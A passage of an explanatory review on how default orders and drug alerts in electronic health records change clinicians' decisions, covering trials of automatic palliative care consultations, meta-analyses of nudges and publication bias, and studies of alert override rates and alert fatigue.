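Palliative care specialists treat the symptoms and stress of serious illness and help patients decide what treatment they want. Patients can receive palliative care alongside treatment meant to cure them, unlike hospice care, which is for people near the end of life. In most hospitals, a patient sees a palliative care specialist only if the doctor in charge thinks to ask for one.

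Courtright, Madden and colleagues (2024), in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, tested an automatic order at 11 hospitals in eight US states. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), dementia or kidney failure. They also had to meet another condition; patients with COPD, for example, had to need oxygen or have been in the hospital twice in the past year.

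Because forbidding palliative care to half of these patients would have been unethical, the researchers randomly varied how likely patients were to get it. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the default at a randomly chosen time. Switches came about every 2.7 months until all 11 hospitals had the default. Until then, the researchers could compare hospitals that had switched with those that had not, and each hospital with its own earlier record. Scott Halpern, the trial's senior researcher, said on a podcast co-hosted by the physician Alex Smith that they chose this design because he had been unable to find hospitals willing to risk being assigned to usual care throughout.

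The software created an order for a palliative care consultation at 2 p.m. on the patient's second day in the hospital. When the attending physician next opened the chart, an alert showed the order, the reason the patient qualified and where to cancel it. The order stayed inactive until 2 p.m. the next day, when it went to the palliative care team unless someone had canceled it. Halpern told Smith that canceling the order took no more effort than placing one normally would. Patients and their families could also decline the consultation.

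This arrangement combined a default with an alert, so it was much harder to overlook than a default tablet count. But clicking past the alert meant accepting the consultation.

### Accepted orders and completed consultations

Raeke (2024), in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, reports that clinicians canceled the default order for a palliative care consultation for fewer than 10% of patients. In the default group, 43.9% of patients received a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and about 45% had an order that nobody canceled or carried out. The default also brought the average consultation forward from 4.6 days after admission to 3.4.

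Some of those patients went home or died before a specialist could see them. For others, the palliative care team had no time or decided that the case was less urgent. The researchers let hospitals decide whether to hire more staff, and any changes they made were small and often temporary. The researchers had expected many orders to go unfilled. They first planned to set the minimum age at 45, but raised it to 65 after a pilot year showed how many patients the lower minimum would send to the palliative care teams.

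Under usual care, attending physicians mostly determined which patients received a consultation by choosing whether to request one. The default shifted much of that choice to the palliative care teams, which passed over several times as many patients as the attending physicians did. Specialists may well be better judges of who needs them. But the teams used their existing methods for busy days, such as reading charts, phoning the attending physician or seeing patients in order of arrival, and the researchers have no systematic record of how they chose. A reader who saw only the physicians' acceptance rate, which was above 90%, could easily conclude that nearly all of these patients needed a specialist.

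Interviews suggest some reasons physicians let the orders stand. The PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, the trial team's project page, summarizes conversations with 28 hospitalists about patients with dementia, for whom cancellations were rarest. The hospitalists were more willing to accept a consultation when the disease was very advanced, when the patient was receiving aggressive treatment, or when the family and the medical team disagreed about its goals. They were also short of time, and some lacked confidence in their own palliative care skills. These reasons suggest that inattention was not the whole explanation. Accepting the default could spare a physician a long and difficult conversation as well as a few clicks, since a specialist would take over the discussion.

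### The effect on patients

The default had no detectable effect on the main outcome, length of hospital stay. Among the 24,065 analyzed stays of at least three days, the median stay was 0.53% shorter with the default (95% confidence interval, 3.51% shorter to 2.53% longer). Penn LDI gives the lengths as 4.9 and 5 days.

The researchers counted each death as one of the longest stays, because otherwise a patient who died on the fourth day would look like someone who had recovered quickly. Smith's co-host Eric Widera objected that a hospital interested in costs would count the actual days. Halpern answered that the researchers had also analyzed the data using actual days and had found the same result.

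Several secondary outcomes did change:

| Outcome | Default compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate order at discharge | 40% higher odds (95% confidence interval, 21% to 63%) |
| Discharge to hospice | 30% higher odds (7% to 57%) |
| Death in the hospital | No significant difference (4.7% with the default, 4.2% without) |

Courtright and Halpern think the default failed to shorten stays overall because more than half of the patients never saw a specialist. To test this, they estimated the effect on patients who received a consultation only because of the default, and found that their median stay was 9.6% shorter. Nobody can identify these patients individually, because some patients who saw a specialist under the default would have seen one anyway, so the researchers inferred the average effect from the whole randomized groups. This avoids the bias in comparing patients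 who saw a specialist with those who did not, who may have differed in how ill they were.

The two results can both be right. The default produced about 27 extra consultations per 100 patients. If each shortened a stay by 9.6% and nothing else changed, the average stay across all 100 would fall by about 2.6%, which is within the trial's margin of error. However, that margin also includes no effect. The 9.6% estimate assumes that the default affected a patient's stay only by leading to a consultation, which may not be true. The palliative care teams saw more than twice as large a share of these patients with little extra staff, so they may have spent less time on people they would have seen anyway. The alert could also have prompted some physicians to discuss the goals of treatment themselves.

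Patients don't necessarily need a shorter hospital stay. The editorial by Smith, Ashwin Kotwal and Lauren Hunt criticized length of stay as a measure that matters more to hospitals than to patients. Halpern agreed, and told Smith that he and Courtright had sworn never to use it as a primary outcome again. They had chosen it because hospitals had built up their palliative care services on the promise of shorter stays.

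The secondary outcomes reflect patients' interests more closely. Do-not-resuscitate orders help patients who would not want resuscitation, and hospice helps those who prefer comfort to further treatment. Hospice use rose but hospital deaths did not, which Halpern regards as a sign, though not proof, that patients got the care they wanted. Hospital deaths are an incomplete check because they leave out patients who die in hospice after discharge. To know whether the consultations helped, the researchers would have needed to ask patients about their symptoms and wishes, or find another way to judge whether treatment matched those wishes. Halpern said there was still no good way to measure that.

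### Asking patients in Tennessee

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial, which randomized 15 outpatient clinics in Tennessee that treated 562 patients with advanced lung or digestive-system cancers. Each week, software scored patients from their records using national guidelines on who needs palliative care. At seven of the clinics, the oncologist received a message explaining why the patient qualified and could stop the referral by replying with a reason. If the oncologist did not object within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a palliative care visit.

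| | Patients at clinics with the default |
|---|---|
| Eligible | 296 |
| Clinician did not opt out | 265 |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 |
| Patient completed a visit within 12 weeks | 130 |

The 130 completed visits amount to 43.9% of the patients, coincidentally the same rate as in the hospital trial, compared with 8.3% at the comparison clinics. Clinicians stopped about a tenth of the referrals, while patients turned down more than a third of those that reached them. The clinicians' most common reason was that the patient's symptoms were not severe enough, but Parikh and colleagues found no meaningful differences in recorded characteristics between the patients whom clinicians opted out and the rest. The clinicians may have known things that were not in the records, or their choices may have had little to do with need.

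The default also seemed to help most among patients whom oncologists had been referring least, just as the statin default had helped a lagging group more. Visits rose from 9.4% to 41.3% among non-Hispanic White patients and from 3.9% to 53.0% among all other patients, including those of unknown race. The second group was small, and the difference between the two increases narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .06).

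After 24 weeks, patients' questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the two sets of clinics, either on quality of life or on whether patients felt heard and understood by their clinicians. Parikh and colleagues point out that about half of the patients who answered the first survey did not complete the last one, partly because nearly a third of all patients in the trial had died. The trial may therefore have missed a real benefit. Patients who saw a specialist typically had about three visits, compared with up to six in earlier trials that improved quality of life, and three may have been too few to produce a benefit.

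Among patients who died, 6.5% at the default clinics received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% at the others. This difference was larger than in a trial of machine-learning prompts for conversations about serious illness, but only 6 patients at the default clinics and 14 at the others received the drugs in that period. Late referrals to hospice did not fall significantly. Parikh and colleagues suggest that defaults aimed at clinicians work best on decisions that clinicians control. An oncologist can stop chemotherapy, but the timing of hospice care also depends on what is available locally.

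Penn's next hospital trial replaces the automatic order with a prompt. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), the registry entry for the study at six Penn hospitals, describes how the prompt encourages clinicians to provide palliative care themselves or call in a specialist when a patient is at high risk of dying within six months. Instead of using length of stay as the main outcome, the researchers will count the days patients spend alive and out of the hospital over those six months.

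## How large the effect is across published studies

The defaults described so far changed what clinicians ordered by between about 5 percentage points, for Penn's search display, and 58 points, for the unticked telemetry box. Systematic reviews gather every study that meets set criteria, so they can show which results are typical. They are less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because the studies measured such different things that reviewers mostly counted successes instead of averaging results.

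### Counting successes

Raban and colleagues found 18 hospital studies, which tested 24 changes to EHRs. Researchers reported improvements from 19 of the 24, including all nine changes to defaults:

| Type of change | Tested | Reported as improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a default | 9 | 9 |
| Making information visible, mostly prices | 6 | 4 |
| Adding or removing options | 5 | 4 |
| Making an option harder to order | 2 | 2 |
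| Reminders or a more prominent position | 2 | 0 |

A default can count as an improvement here merely because ordering moved in the direction the hospital intended. The nine successes include Hershey's ticked box for platelet counts, which the hospital unticked after clinicians complained, and Penn's default of 10 opioid tablets, which left the average prescription unchanged. Other successes look more useful to patients. A newborn intensive care unit made antibiotic orders stop automatically after 48 hours, and use of injected antibiotics fell by 25%. Another hospital stopped reporting urine cultures by default for patients without catheters, and treatment of bacteria causing no symptoms fell by 36 percentage points.

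The evidence behind this perfect record is weak. Raban and colleagues judged only one of the 18 studies to be at low risk of bias, and it tested a pharmacist's note on a laboratory result, not a default. Excluding the studies at high risk raised the success rate across all types of change to 13 out of 14, so the high success rate does not depend on the worst studies. But nearly all of the remaining studies had a moderate risk of bias or gave too little information to judge.

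Wang and Groene, who reviewed 17 studies of physicians, also describe changes to defaults as consistently effective. However, three of the seven studies they put in that category tested "active choice", which prompts the physician to accept or cancel an order but preselects neither. Active choice increased orders for colonoscopies and mammograms by about 12 percentage points and for flu vaccines by 6.6 points. The estimate for statins was 4.1 points, with a confidence interval from −0.8 to 13.1, so it could be due to chance.

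Results from primary care are more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues included only randomized trials and rated about 80% of the 54 they found as having a moderate risk of bias. Success depended heavily on what the researchers measured:

| What the trials measured | Measures | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and care planning | 38 | 30 |
| Whether patients got effective care | 48 | 19 |
| Safe prescribing | 12 | 4 |
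| Avoiding unnecessary tests | 4 | 0 |
| Clinical outcomes, such as blood pressure | 7 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues did not break these results down by type of nudge, so the table can't show whether defaults did better than alerts or reminders. They found that nudges meant to increase a behavior succeeded on 52 of 95 measures, while those meant to reduce one succeeded on 1 of 11. The second result seems to conflict with the large drop in telemetry orders. The type of nudge may explain the difference, because an unticked box works even if clinicians do nothing, while an alert works only if they act on it. Eleven measures are too few to be conclusive, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against concluding that nudges can't reduce a behavior. The trials also rarely recorded whether clinicians accepted or declined the nudge, so a null result could mean that they rejected it or never noticed it.

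None of these reviews gives an average effect for defaults. The nearest benchmark is for clinical decision support in general, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions, often through alerts. Kwan and colleagues (2020), cited by Raban and colleagues, pooled 108 studies and found that decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 4.0 to 7.6). The randomized trials of preticked NSAIDs and of opioid defaults in the Bronx found similar effects of 6.7 and 7.6 points. Several other defaults had effects three to ten times as large.

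### How many of the available orders moved

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these defaults because the hospitals started from such different rates. Penn's generic checkbox could add at most 25 points, since 75% of prescriptions were already generic, while Hershey's platelet box could add 93. A fairer measure is the share of orders that switched to the new default, among those that did not already match it. At Penn, generic prescribing rose by 23 of the 25 available points, or 92%. The studies don't report this share, so the figures below are calculated from their published percentages.

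| Default | Orders matching it without the default | With the default | Share of movable orders that moved | Check on other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drug, Weill Cornell | 39.7% | 95.9% | 93% | None |
| Generic drug, Penn checkbox | 75% | 98% | 92% | None |
| Chlorhexidine mouthwash | 55.3% | 90.4% | 79% | None |
| No telemetry | 20.9% | 78.7% | 73% | Other order sets |
| 90-day statin supply | 70.7% | 91.7% | 69% | Thyroid prescriptions |
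| Platelet count | 7.0% | 59.4% | 56% | Default switched back |
| 10 opioid tablets or fewer, Bronx | 38.3% | 54.1% | 12% | Randomized sites |
| NSAID | 36.3% | 43.0% | 11% | Randomized clinicians |

The statin and Bronx shares use the adjusted effects, 20.3 and 7.6 points, which allow for changes in the comparison group.

The studies differ in design, so small differences between rows mean little. The calculation also assumes that the default could change every order, although some patients should not get the default. But even among patients with no recorded contraindication to NSAIDs, the preticked box changed only about 11% of the orders it could have changed.

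### Why the shares differ

Both randomized trials are at the bottom of the table, possibly because the other studies mistook background trends for effects of the default. In the Bronx, ignoring the control sites would have raised the share from 12% to 26%, a large error, but the result would still be less than half the share for platelet counts. In the statin study, the comparison with thyroid prescriptions lowered the share only from 72% to 69%. Randomized trials can also find large effects. In the Tennessee palliative care trial, the default moved about 39% of the available patients to a completed visit, even though many patients declined.

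Research on another kind of nudge gives a rough idea of how much study design matters. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) pooled studies that prompted clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about what they want from treatment. The odds that clinicians documented such a conversation rose 2.2-fold in randomized trials and 4.1-fold in before-and-after studies without a control group. From a starting rate of 20% of patients, those increases would raise documentation to about 35% and 51%, respectively. The difference between study designs could be due to chance (P = .18). Only one of the 51 studies in the review tested a default by itself.

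The effort of opting out doesn't explain the ranking. Clinicians had to type a new number to change the opioid default but only click to undo the NSAID default, yet the two shares are nearly identical. Few clinicians reversed a generic substitution, although that also took only about one click.

Whether the choice was binary matters somewhat more, partly because of how researchers measure change. Cutting a prescription from 30 tablets to 20 brings it closer to a default of 10 but counts as no change under the Bronx measure. Counting tablets avoids this problem, but prescriptions in the UCSF experiment still moved at most about a fifth as far as the default did. The default's effect on opioid quantities therefore looks modest on either measure. NSAID orders, however, were a yes-or-no choice and moved just as little, so a binary choice does not guarantee a large effect.

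Clinicians' existing views are the explanation that best fits the differences in the table. Over 90% of the brand-name orders changed, and most doctors probably had no firm preference for the brand, but few of the NSAID and opioid orders changed, and doctors had medical reasons to resist both of those defaults. The clearest evidence is that Penn's physicians overrode the generic default far more often for Synthroid than for most drugs, even though doing so took the same click on the same form.

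*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review of research on self-regulation, describes a similar pattern outside medicine. How susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors, but not on whether they decide quickly or deliberately, or on whether anyone tells them about the nudge.

This explanation of the table is somewhat circular, because the main sign that clinicians lacked a firm view is that they accepted the default. Platelet counts show the problem, since clinicians rarely ordered them before the change and complained about them afterward, yet 56% of the available orders changed. A hospital could test the explanation by asking clinicians, before it changes the default, what they would order for a set of patients, and then checking whether those with the firmest views opt out most.

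### Missing failures in research on nudges

A hospital that changes a default and sees no effect has little reason to publish the result. If such results go unreported, published effects will be larger on average than real ones. The best evidence on this problem comes from outside medicine.

For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete trial records of two US "nudge units", teams that help government agencies test small changes to things like letters and emails. In 126 randomized trials covering 23 million people, nudges increased the behavior the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

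In the 2020 version of DellaVigna and Linos's paper, the typical academic nudge had 484 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 6 points. If the true effect was 2 points, a study of that size would usually reach statistical significance only when chance had exaggerated the result. They estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about a tenth of the academic trials that had no significant result. The nudge units typically had about 10,000 people per group and kept a record of every trial.

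A few faulty studies also inflated the academic average. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) traced the three largest effects in that average to one supermarket experiment on organic bananas, which compared sales with the previous week's instead of with those of a randomized control group. DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the largest effects and lowered the average to 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

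A larger dispute followed *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), which pooled more than 200 studies. The average effect, after a correction to the paper, was 0.43 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to roughly 69%. Defaults had a larger effect than the average, 0.62 in the original version.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using statistical models that estimate how many unfavorable results are missing. The overall average effect fell to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. An effect of 0.58 would raise a 50% share to about 74%, while an effect of 0.12 would raise it to about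 55%. The evidence for this category favored neither an effect nor its absence. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favored an effect by about three to one.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as one of a few exceptions to the claim in their title, citing the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues.

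Later work has not settled the size of the effect. A working paper listed by New Economics Papers (2025) combined earlier meta-analyses of nudges and related techniques and put the corrected average at 0.063, with large unexplained differences between results. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives 0.58 for defaults, but this is based on only 14 results and has a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

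Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that an average near zero is misleading. The correction models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire. Yet 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. The data are consistent with researchers leaving many failures unpublished, but also with most nudges having small positive effects and a few having large ones. Replication Index also estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly. This is good evidence that some nudges work but little evidence about the typical nudge, because the estimate leaves out negative results.

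### How much of this applies to defaults

DellaVigna and Linos excluded default changes from both sets of trials, partly because government teams could rarely make them, and noted that defaults tend to have larger effects. The nudge units' figure of 1.4 points is therefore not a forecast for defaults. The academic sample did include one study that compared opting in with opting out. Economists registering for a conference paid a fee to offset their travel emissions 39% of the time when they had to opt in and 44% when they had to opt out. The 5-point difference is about 8% of the choices that could have changed, slightly below the shares for NSAIDs and opioids.

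The corrected estimates from Maier and colleagues include defaults, but not as a separate category. Converted to the same scale, the NSAID and Bronx opioid effects are between 0.15 and 0.2, close to the corrected 0.12 for structural nudges. The effects of Hershey's platelet default and Weill Cornell's generic substitution are about 1.6 and about 2.0, far above even the uncorrected average.

Selective publication can't plausibly have produced effects that large. It exaggerates results mainly by favoring small studies whose results were inflated by chance. Olson and colleagues counted thousands of transfusions at Hershey, and the effect disappeared when the hospital unticked the preselected box. Weill Cornell's software recorded each substitution. For large effects from studies without a comparison group, other changes at the hospital are a more serious concern than chance.

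Hospitals tend to change defaults that they expect to work, and they may publish mainly the ones that did, so nine successes out of nine is a poor guide to what the next default will do. Some failures have been published, such as the forced choice about NSAIDs and the removal of the emergency department's default of 15 opioid tablets, which changed almost nothing. The published studies can't show how many others went unreported. Hospitals could find out by recording the result of every default they change, including those that make no difference, as the nudge units did.

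## How often prescribers dismiss drug warnings, and what happens when they cannot

Clinicians leave many defaults in place but dismiss most drug warnings from ordering software. A prescriber overrides an alert by continuing with the original order, often after picking a reason from a list. The override rate is the share of alerts that prescribers override.

### Override rates in different systems

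Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. These figures are rough, since the review gives one study's rate as 53.4% in one place and 60.0% in another. But in nearly all the studies, prescribers overrode more than half of the alerts.

Override rates in individual systems depend heavily on what the alerts are about. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) reports that the number of opioid allergy alerts at two Boston teaching hospitals grew from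 10,500 in 2004 to 55,048 in 2013, while the override rate rose by a few points to nearly 90%.

Prescribers in primary care practices affiliated with the same two hospitals dismissed interaction alerts much less often. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, attribute the relatively few false alarms there to the health system's years of work removing unimportant warnings. That may explain the lower rate, but interaction alerts in a clinic and allergy alerts on a ward are too different for a firm comparison.

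More recent data extend the range in both directions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower warning at Sanford Health, a US health system. The warning appeared when a clinician ordered ibuprofen or a similar painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the drug's breakdown, which can raise the risk of side effects.

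| Warning about | Where and when | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | Birmingham, Alabama, 2023 | 98.9% |
| Drug interactions | Medina, 2020 | 92.3% |
| Opioid allergies | Two Boston hospitals, 2013 | 89.7% |
| Drug interactions | Harvard-affiliated primary care, 2009–2011 | 60.2% |
| Painkillers and genes | Sanford Health, 2020–2024 | 37.4% |

The Sanford alert was unusual because it was set to remove the painkiller unless the clinician chose to keep it. Even so, override rates varied widely between departments. Emergency clinicians overrode 4% of the alerts (3 of 75), family and internal medicine clinicians 52%, and rheumatologists 57% (64 of 112).

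Patients' prescription histories probably explain much of this variation. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had already had a prescription for one of these painkillers, but only 4% for patients who had not. Many rheumatology patients have taken such drugs for years for chronic joint pain, while emergency doctors are often writing the first prescription. Primary care clinicians still overrode alerts more often than others after Massmann and colleagues adjusted for earlier prescriptions.

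A few badly designed alerts can also affect a hospital's overall override rate. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic, excluding interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. One, a reminder to verify the drugs a patient had been taking at home, appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. A panel of the hospital's experts explained that it interrupted physicians who opened the list of these drugs before the pharmacist had finished with it. The overrides showed only that the alert had gone to the wrong person or appeared too early.

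### Which overrides were appropriate

An override is appropriate if expert reviewers later judge it clinically right, for example because the patient no longer takes one of the two drugs in the warning. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts and ranged from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts.

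Reviewers within the same study usually agreed. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and reach 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. The wide spread therefore probably comes from differences in the hospitals' alerts and in the criteria each review team applied.

In the Harvard study, Slight and colleagues had a physician and a pharmacist sort 496 overrides by how dangerous the drug combination was. They judged 338 of them, or 68.2%, appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction that some antidepressants can cause when combined with other drugs. The team then read patients' charts only for the 338 overrides judged appropriate, so the other 158 could include some for which the prescriber had an unusual but sound reason.

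The 68.2% can't be generalized to all 14,966 overrides in those practices, because the researchers sampled only prescribers with high override rates. From those who had received at least 20 alerts, they picked the 62 with the highest rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. Someone who overrides almost everything will probably override more of the important warnings too, which would make the figure for ordinary prescribers higher. But some of the 62 may have had high rates because their patients had taken the same combinations safely for years, which would make the figure for ordinary prescribers lower. It isn't possible to tell from the sample which effect was larger.

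An appropriate override can also depend on follow-up that the prescriber does not carry out. Prescribers had to choose a reason for each override, and the most common was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. Slight and colleagues checked 121 of the appropriate overrides with that reason and found that prescribers had ordered the test in time in 43 (35.5%). Across all reasons, prescribers followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, which is 43% of the original 496 overrides.

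The published percentages imply that staff physicians, despite their greater experience, followed through on about 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with about 75% for the other prescribers in the sample. The sample had only 62 prescribers, so a few forgetful physicians could account for much of the gap. In Medina, physicians justified 60% of overrides by promising to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, but Alanazi and colleagues had no data on whether they did so.

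### One thousand hypothetical alerts

The share of overrides that experts judge appropriate depends mostly on how many of the alerts were worth showing, and less on prescribers' judgment. In the invented example below, three prescribers each see the same 1,000 alerts, only 50 of which should change the order.

| Prescriber | Overrides among 950 unimportant alerts | Overrides among 50 important alerts | Override rate | Appropriate overrides |
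|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert and is usually right | 890 | 10 | 90% | 98.9% |
| Overrides nine in ten at random | 855 | 45 | 90% | 95% |
| Overrides everything unread | 950 | 50 | 100% | 95% |

The careful prescriber and the random one both override 90% of alerts, but the careful one lets 10 dangerous orders through and the random one lets through 45. Reviewers who examined only the overrides would judge 95% of the random prescriber's appropriate. This high figure would be the same for the prescriber who never read the alerts.

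Researchers would need to review accepted alerts as well to tell these prescribers apart. They could then calculate the share of important alerts each prescriber overrode, which was 20%, 90% and 100%. Studies of appropriateness rarely do this. The 68.2% in the Harvard study could come from fairly careful prescribers who saw many important alerts, or from prescribers who overrode nearly everything in a system where about two-thirds of the alerts were unnecessary.

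Even a small share of wrong overrides matters when a single one can be disastrous, as when UCSF staff dismissed warnings about a 38-fold antibiotic overdose. Alerts can also do good even if prescribers override most of them. A warning that persuades one prescriber in ten can noticeably reduce the use of a dangerous drug combination if the other nine were right to carry on. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. These included 8 of 13 randomized trials and 50 of 56 other studies, but most of the research was of low quality.

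### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people see many irrelevant alerts and start paying less attention to them. Hospital staff and researchers often blame it for high override rates, but few have tested how it works. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too little time to pick out the useful alerts from all the others, or they may become desensitized, gradually ceasing to notice an alert that worked when it was new. A hospital would address overload by showing fewer alerts and desensitization by changing how old alerts look.

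The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. They received about 326,000 drug alerts about interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated ones the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

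The results for reminders fit the overload explanation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so general busyness does not seem to be the cause.

For drug alerts, the estimated effect of repetition was similar but no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Physicians accepted only 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners 0.9%, so the rate had little room to fall. If a clinician overrode a drug alert the first time, the chance of overriding a repeat was 99.9%, but this is less informative than it looks because the override rate for drug alerts in general was almost as high.

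Repeated overrides may also reflect consistent judgment rather than fatigue, since a warning that was irrelevant to a patient in January is usually still irrelevant in March. Consistency explains repeated warnings less well when clinicians had accepted the same warning for the same patient earlier in the year. They overrode 58.4% of those repeats, perhaps because something about the patient had changed or because they had stopped reading the warnings.

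Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. They tracked six new reminders from the month each was introduced, and only a flu vaccination reminder showed an early peak followed by a decline, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small sample, and none was a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomized study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

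Allergy alerts in the Alabama data were frequent and often uninformative. The average patient with any allergy alert had 11 in a year. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52%, staff had given it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely turn off many of these alerts by assuming that patients who have already received a drug tolerate it. But a dose record does not show how the patient reacted, and the same pattern would appear if clinicians overrode every alert.

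Prescribers at this hospital overrode alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions almost as often as other alerts (98.5% versus 98.9%). Physicians told the researchers informally that they learn to expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the software's default. The hospital's records would then contain thousands of override reasons that prescribers had not considered.

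*Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology* reports that clinicians spent a median of seven seconds (range 2 to 68) on alerts about genes and drugs, and dismissed 42% of them. Seven seconds is too short to look anything up in the chart but long enough to recognize a familiar warning, so short reading times don't prove inattention. The study had only 26 alerts, so it can't show whether the quick decisions were worse.

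The timing of alerts matters as well as their number. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Some said that useless alerts did not tire them because they had stopped relying on the alerts. These staff might report no fatigue and still miss important warnings.

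Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by turning off irrelevant alerts, but a lower override rate afterward doesn't show that anyone is paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant alerts were retired. Suppose the hospital had turned off 50 of every 100 alerts, all of which pharmacists used to override. Pharmacists would still override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without changing their behavior, though they would benefit from having 50 fewer interruptions.

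### A password from the pharmacist

Some hospitals make drug alerts harder to override in the hope that prescribers will think first. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a physician who wanted to prescribe two drugs that should not normally be combined had to contact a hospital pharmacist for a password, which changed every day. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) analyzed a year of these alerts in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

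The system logged 1,449 alerts among about 269,000 prescriptions. Many were repeats, partly because physicians who did not know the system clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, accidentally canceled the order, and started again. The researchers counted repeated alerts for the same patient, drugs and physician as one, which left 170. Physicians obtained a password and went ahead in 111 of these cases (65.3%) and gave up the order in the other 59.

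Physicians could not have made these overrides by reflex. Nasuhara and colleagues conclude that they knew about the danger and prescribed the drugs anyway. For the most common combination, statins with fibrates (two kinds of drug that lower blood fats), physicians overrode 35 alerts and accepted 8. They accepted more than half of the alerts for an antidiarrheal drug with iron tablets, which the researchers describe as a low-risk pair. So physicians were not simply accepting the most serious warnings. They may have dropped the iron or the antidiarrheal drug because the patient could easily do without it.

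The study can't show how much the password reduced overrides, because it had no comparison group with an ordinary alert. It also provides little evidence about safety. The researchers found no recorded harm from the interactions after the 111 overrides, but if the true risk were as high as 2.7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 111 cases. The physicians' reasons for overriding are mostly unknown, because nearly all of them chose "others" when the screen required them to select a reason.

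### A hard stop for warfarin and an antibiotic

A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician changes it or obtains an exception. Brian Strom and colleagues tested one in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010. It applied to orders combining the anticoagulant warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions proven to matter, so the trial avoided the common problem of trivial warnings.

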